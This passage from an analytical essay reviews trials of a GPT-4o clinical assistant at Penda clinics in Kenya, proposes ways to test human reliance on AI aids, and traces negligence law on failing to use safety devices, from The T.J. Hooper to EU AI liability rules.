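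Among clinicians with the assistant, the share of visits that triggered a red alert before any correction fell from 45% to 35% over the study. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning, which would be the opposite of deskilling. The clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid an alert. The doctors on the panel could judge only the written record, which the assistant is meant to improve, so some of the apparent gain may reflect better notes rather than better care.

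Every clinician who had the assistant and answered a survey said it had improved their care. Such impressions can be wrong. In a 2025 study by the evaluator METR, cited by AI Frontiers, software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of Penda patients whose clinicians had the assistant said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. OpenAI funded the Penda study and took part in the analysis.

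### Did patients do better?

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a later randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics. Between April and July 2025, they enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers, about half of whom had the assistant. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the assistant (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment, which reversed the direction of the result, was needed because the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the assistant group and 401 in the other. But a benefit that appears only after adjustment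 is weak evidence, and the trial doesn't show that the assistant prevents treatment failures.

The notes improved again, and experts were more likely to approve of the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan. But the researchers found no clear difference in whether clinicians used antibiotics correctly, diagnosed high blood pressure or recognised malnutrition. The title of the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* therefore slightly overstates the results.

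One explanation is that most errors don't lead to treatment failure within two weeks. In the earlier study, the assistant prevented treatment errors in about 72 of every 1,000 visits. The trial's best estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients. If both figures are right, clinicians have to avoid about 14 errors to prevent one failure. Preventing errors is still worthwhile, since some cause harm later or waste the patient's money, but the reduction in errors is much larger than the short-term benefit to patients.

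Clinicians also did not act on much of the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the advice mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. If partial compliance counts as half, they acted on 48% of the advice, close to the half assumed in the arithmetic above. Unlike in the earlier study, nobody offered them incentives to use the assistant.

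About 4% of the reviewed advice was unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, so the assistant could cause errors as well as prevent them. Reviewers found no cases where it had caused serious harm. There were 14 deaths or hospital admissions with the assistant and 17 without it, far too few to rule out a substantial increase. Agweyu and colleagues caution that they did not set a non-inferiority margin in advance, so the trial can't establish that working with the assistant is as safe as working without it. An upper limit of 8% higher odds of treatment failure would have met many reasonable margins, but meeting a margin chosen after the results are known is much weaker evidence.

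### Before an assistant becomes the default

For Penda, leaving the assistant on while collecting more evidence seems reasonable. The assistant costs about four cents per patient, spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents, and a large increase in treatment failures is unlikely. A hospital staffed by specialists can't rely on the same result, because its doctors may make fewer and different errors. The case for using assistants in laboratories is much weaker, since LabSafety Bench, LABSHIELD and LabOPBench don't measure how people perform with a model's help.

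A laboratory could start by running the assistant in shadow mode. The assistant would comment on plans for experiments, and people would review the same plans as usual without seeing its comments. Safety staff could then count the hazards that the reviewers missed but the assistant caught, and the false alarms it would have given. This would let the laboratory measure the correlation between the assistant's errors and people's, instead of assuming it, before the assistant could influence anyone.

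Shadow mode can't show how people will react to the warnings. Serious laboratory accidents are too rare to measure in an ordinary trial, but safety staff could plant harmless signs of danger, such as a wrong label on a bottle of water, and randomly assign the assistant to half the research groups. They could set the assistant to give no warning about some of the planted hazards. If groups with the assistant found fewer of those hazards than groups without it, they would be relying on it too much. For other hazards, the assistant could give wrong advice, to test whether people correct it or follow it as the nurses did.

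Clinics can measure what happens to patients, but they need large trials. Agweyu and colleagues report that it would take more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare outcomes such as death, and they decided not to extend their trial. Penda's clinics had 52,409 visits that met the criteria for the earlier study in 11 weeks, so they would reach 100,000 in about five months. Obtaining consent from that many people and following them up would be harder. If a health service plans to introduce an assistant everywhere, it could randomly choose which clinics get it first and use hospital and death records to compare them with the rest.

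Both Kenyan studies tested GPT-4o, and Penda designed its system so that it can swap in another model. A better model should miss less and give fewer false alarms, but clinicians may check its advice less carefully, which would make its remaining errors more dangerous. A clinic could run each new model in shadow mode before using it, and repeat the tests with deliberately wrong advice whenever clinicians begin to accept noticeably more of the assistant's suggestions.

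## When the law faults people for not using an available device

Regulators decide before an accident whether people must use an aid, while courts usually take up the question afterwards, when an injured person sues for negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. The injured person normally has to prove that the other side was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm, so someone who blames a hospital or a shipowner for working without a device starts with the burden of proof.

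### Two tugs without working radios

In March 1928, the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Virginia heading north, each towing three barges of coal. They passed the shelter of Delaware Breakwater around midnight on 8 March in fair weather. A gale caught them off New Jersey the next day, and the last barge in each tow sank on 10 March, after the tugs rescued the crews.

A government station broadcast weather forecasts every morning and evening. The morning forecast on 8 March included increasing winds, and the evening forecast was that they would become "fresh to strong". Four other tugs on the same route took shelter at the breakwater, and three of their masters testified that they had received forecasts by radio. The masters of the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had their own radios, but neither worked properly. Both admitted they would probably have taken shelter if they had heard the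 forecasts.

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1931), the trial judge in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York relied on custom. One master testified that 90% of coastal tugs had radios. The judge called this "almost a universal practice" and concluded that the owner should have supplied working sets.

On appeal, the Second Circuit reached the same result for a different reason in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Judge Learned Hand found no general custom, because only one company supplied radios and the others left it to their crews. He was counting owners who provided a radio, while the trial judge had counted tugs that carried one. Hand held that the lack of a custom was no excuse, since "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

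The case could have been decided without that famous passage. Hand added that some tug owners had thought radios necessary, and that the court could at least say those owners were right. A radio was also cheap and fairly reliable, and the masters of the other tugs had shown how careful masters used the forecasts.

The evidence from the other tugs was a little weaker than it looks, because some masters were partly following the tugs ahead of them. Also, nobody counted how often tugs took shelter in harbour from forecast gales that never came. Those lost days are a disadvantage of carrying a radio, just as nuisance alerts are a disadvantage of using an automated aid.

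### Putting a price on a precaution

Hand later expressed the duty of care as a formula, in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). A barge called the *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier in January 1944, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with a cargo of flour. Nearby tugs could have pumped out the water, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The barge's attendant had left 21 hours before it broke loose. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the loss it would cause (L) and the burden of preventing it (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

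B < P × L

Hand put no figures into the formula. The court held only that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during daylight working hours, and it let the owner recover two-thirds of the loss from the sinking.

The formula works as written for a precaution that removes the whole risk. An automated aid removes part of the risk and may add some of its own, so the burden should be compared with the loss it avoids on balance:

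B < (1 − risk ratio) × P × L

The hypothetical bleeding monitor shows the difference. Suppose a missed bleed causes an average loss of $200,000 and the monitor costs $50 per operation, including the time nurses spend on false alarms.

| Per operation | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a missed bleed without the monitor | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected loss without the monitor | $200 | $20 |
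| Risk ratio with the monitor | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Loss avoided | $100 | −$8 |
| Cost of the monitor | $50 | $50 |
| Negligent to go without it? | Yes | No |

If the monitor cost $150, the original formula would still require it at the first hospital, because $150 is less than $200. But the hospital would be paying $150 to avoid a loss of $100.

The plaintiff in a civil case generally has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not. The monitor is worth $50 at the first hospital if its true risk ratio is below 0.75. The invented trial estimated the ratio at 0.5, with an interval from 0.23 to 1.07, so a ratio below 0.75 is about 85% likely if nothing else is known. A court could therefore find the hospital negligent for not using a monitor that had failed the net-benefit standard. The two standards serve different purposes. A hospital that waits for 95% confidence is trying to avoid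 a useless purchase, while a court has to decide which of two parties bears a loss that has already happened.

### Doctors and the weight of custom

Courts have usually let the medical profession set its own standard of care. As Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) explain in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, American law traditionally requires a doctor to show the skill and knowledge that other doctors normally have, which expert witnesses describe. Under this rule, a doctor can hardly be negligent for not using an aid that almost no other doctor uses, however good it is. Courts in some states now consider what a reasonable doctor would do instead.

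The best-known exception is the Washington Supreme Court's *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling had been seeing the same eye doctors since 1959, but they did not measure her eye pressure until October 1968, when she was 32. They found glaucoma, which had already destroyed most of her field of vision. Experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The court still held the doctors negligent because the test was simple, cheap and harmless, and it quoted Hand's opinion in the tug case.

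The judges did not work out what testing everyone would cost. One in 25,000 younger patients has glaucoma, so if each test cost $10, finding one case would cost $250,000. If 1% of healthy patients had a high reading, another 250 people would need further tests for every real case. Saving a young woman's sight might well be worth that. But the majority left the probability out of Hand's formula, arguing that the one patient in 25,000 was entitled to the same protection as people over 40, among whom glaucoma is at least 500 times as common.

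Justice Utter agreed with the result but thought it illogical to call the doctors careless when they had done everything their profession prescribed. He considered the decision close to strict liability, which means paying for harm without being at fault. Strict liability seems the more honest explanation, because it would compensate the patient without claiming that a whole profession had been negligent.

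The state legislature responded with a statute on the standard of care, but in *Gates v. Jensen* (1979) the same court held that reasonable care could still require more than the profession's usual practice. The patient in *Gates* was 54 and very short-sighted, which doubled her risk of glaucoma, so the case for testing her was much stronger.

### How carbon dioxide monitors became expected

In November 1987, LaVerne Thompson, a healthy 36-year-old, had a routine operation under general anaesthesia in Washington, D.C. Her family alleged that a nurse had put the breathing tube into her oesophagus instead of her windpipe. The surgeon noticed that her blood was dark, a sign of too little oxygen. Her heart then stopped. Staff revived her, but she suffered permanent brain damage.

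A carbon dioxide monitor, or capnograph, can reveal a misplaced breathing tube within a few breaths, because the lungs give off carbon dioxide and the stomach does not. The hospital had not supplied one, and a jury awarded Thompson $4.586 million. The hospital lost its appeal in *Washington v. Washington Hospital Center* (D.C. Court of Appeals, 1990). The court had to decide whether a reasonable juror could find that a prudent hospital of the same kind, anywhere in the country, would have provided the monitor by November 1987.

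The family's expert could not say how many hospitals had the monitors. Cass (1991), in *From the Literature*, reports that the expert knew of five, including the expert's own. But Harvard's hospitals had called carbon dioxide monitoring "an emerging standard" in 1986, and the American Society of Anesthesiologists had encouraged it that October. According to Casebriefsco's case summary, *Washington v. Washington Hospital Center*, even the hospital's expert said many hospitals were converting to the monitors by 1987.

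The most damaging evidence came from the hospital's own head of anaesthesiology, who had requested the monitors about ten months before the operation and had written that without them the hospital would fail to meet the national standard of care. At trial, the same doctor testified that no such standard existed in November 1987. The request was strong evidence that the hospital knew of the danger, but managers who learn from such a case may discourage staff from putting safety worries in writing.

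Cass notes that nobody at trial disputed that a monitor would have prevented the injury. A letter in the same newsletter, APSF's *Apnea Issue More Important Than Monitors*, objects that the debate was almost entirely about the missing monitor. The writer asked why the staff had stopped a healthy woman's own breathing for such an operation. A missing device is easy to identify in hindsight, and a lawsuit may give it too much weight compared with a doubtful decision.

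Insurers can change practice faster than courts. In July 1987, the main malpractice insurer in Massachusetts agreed to discount premiums for anaesthesiologists who used carbon dioxide monitors and oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood. Within six months, 97% of the anaesthesiologists it insured had installed both.

### What this means for AI aids

In these judgments, the courts relied on how simple and cheap the device was, who already used it, and what professional bodies and the defendants had said about it. None of the judgments seems to have rested on a trial that compared accident rates with and without the device. This approach was reasonable for a radio or a carbon dioxide monitor, because anyone can see how the information prevents the accident, but it is much less reasonable for an AI aid, which can catch many errors without making patients healthier.

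The wording of medical guidelines could matter in court. A jury held a hospital liable for not having carbon dioxide monitoring, even though anaesthesiologists had only "encouraged" it. The European endoscopy society's narrow vote for polyp-detecting software could serve as similar evidence against a doctor who works without it. The American panel's statement that doctors should not feel obliged to use the software would help the doctor.

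For now, Sánchez thinks medical AI is used too unevenly for failing to use it to count as negligence. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, a June 2026 paper, describes an emerging argument that doctors could be negligent if they ignore a highly accurate tool that would have prevented an error. Sánchez cites a September 2026 article reporting that the body that handles negligence claims for England's health service had received its first claims naming the use of AI as a possible factor. These are allegations, not rulings, and they concern care in which staff used AI rather than went without it.

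### Could negligence law make doctors depend on machines?

Fear of lawsuits has helped keep electronic fetal monitors in use. In *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) argue that the legal pressure will be stronger for machine diagnosis, because existing malpractice law will require its use once it is demonstrably better than human diagnosis. A doctor who overrules the machine would then risk a lawsuit, and a hospital would have little reason to pay doctors to repeat the machine's work. As fewer doctors diagnosed patients, fewer would be able to notice the machine's mistakes or supply independent diagnoses for it to learn from.

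The proposed remedy is to change the standard of care so that doctors must keep a meaningful part in diagnosis. The effect on patients depends on whether the doctor improves the machine's result. Suppose the machine alone misdiagnoses 5% of patients, and the machine and a doctor together misdiagnose 6%. Keeping the doctor would add one misdiagnosis per 100 patients now, in return for protection against a future loss of skill that nobody has measured. Having doctors regularly diagnose a sample of cases before they see the machine's answer might preserve their skill with less harm to patients.

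A commentator replies in a piece published by Equitable Growth that hospitals can't remove doctors, because doctors later judge whether a diagnosis was right. The commentator thinks the real difficulty is still far off, when software starts recommending treatments without being able to explain why. The reply is only partly convincing, because a biopsy or the course of an illness can often show whether a diagnosis was right. Someone still has to interpret the biopsy, but software may take over that job too.

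The argument's first step, a machine that outperforms doctors, is also further away than Froomkin and colleagues' title suggests. In the large mammography trials, at least one radiologist still read every image, so the trials can't show that a machine alone would do better. Evidence on deskilling also conflicts. But the legal pressure can begin before machines outperform doctors, as soon as doctors believe that disagreeing with one will look bad in court.

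### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

In March 2020, Tobia and colleagues tested that belief on about 2,000 American adults. Each person read about a cancer patient whose hospital routinely used an AI to recommend a dose of chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The patient came to harm in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

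Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 for *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. They added German adults and 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
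|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose, followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Every group gave its lowest rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice, going against both the AI and normal practice. When the AI's advice was unusual, Americans in 2020 thought better of a doctor who followed it and gave five times the usual dose than of one who ignored it and gave the usual dose. In the later samples, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Following normal practice therefore did not clearly protect the doctor once an AI had advised against it.

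American adults also gave doctors a smaller penalty for rejecting standard advice in the later study, 0.7 points instead of 1.9. Neither study included a doctor who worked without AI, so the results can't show whether installing an AI system increases a hospital's legal risk. The participants heard no expert witnesses and did not discuss the case with other jurors. Doing so could have changed their views considerably.

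In 2025, Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. According to AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, 72.9% held the radiologist liable for the missed bleed if an AI had flagged it, and 50.0% if the AI had missed it too. For cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%.

Fewer participants held the radiologist liable when they knew how often the AI was wrong. When they learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, the share who held the radiologist liable for overruling it on the bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that when the radiologist and the AI both missed the bleed, the share fell from half to a third once participants knew how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan. A hospital that measures its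 AI's error rates could therefore protect its doctors as well as its patients.

The order of work also affects blame. In a follow-up study, which AJMC (2026) also attributes to Bernstein and colleagues, a radiologist again dismissed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of participants found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had looked at the scan once, but only 53% did when the radiologist had looked twice. Looking twice may also improve the reading, though it uses up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

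Jurors see the cases that ended badly, not the false alarms that a radiologist was right to dismiss. In the German mammography study, radiologists dismissed about half of the safety-net alerts they saw. If they had been afraid to dismiss any, more than a thousand extra women would have faced further checks, most of which would probably have found no cancer.

### European rules that put the burden on the aid

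European law puts more of the burden on the companies that make AI aids. Besides its duty on automation bias, the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Hospitals and other users must assign the oversight to competent people. Laux and Ruschemeier believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because proving that automation bias affected a decision requires knowing what an unbiased person would have decided.

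Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies Hand's formula to human overseers. Htin argues that if an AI finds tumours in patterns no doctor can see, the doctor's burden of checking its answer "approaches infinity", and the formula stops being useful. That overstates the problem, since the doctor can still order another test. But Htin is right that an overseer can be blamed for a design fault. After the fatal Uber crash of 2018, prosecutors charged the test car's safety driver with negligent homicide, while the company reached a civil settlement with the victim's family.

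Htin would presume a developer negligent when an AI causes unexplained harm, unless the developer followed a recognised standard for managing risk. Texas already protects developers who follow such standards. Htin's proposal would give companies a clear target, but it would also let an industry's own standards define reasonable care, which Hand refused to allow in the tug case.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, covers software. An injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Htin highlights a rule for technically complex products such as AI. If the complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but the injured person shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, a court must presume it and the maker has to disprove it.

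Such a rule need not keep a good aid off the market. At the first hospital, the bleeding monitor prevents 12 missed bleeds in 20,000 operations and causes two. If the maker had to pay $200,000 for each of the two and added this to the price, the monitor would cost $70 per operation instead of $50. It would still prevent $120 of harm per operation, and the two patients it harmed would receive compensation. They might struggle to prove that the monitor caused the miss, though, because it can look just like one the nurse would have made without the monitor.

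If an aid would have saved a patient but nobody used it, the Directive offers no remedy, because no product caused the injury. The patient can only sue the doctor or hospital for negligence. Where custom sets the standard of care, the patient must show that others in the profession were already using the aid.
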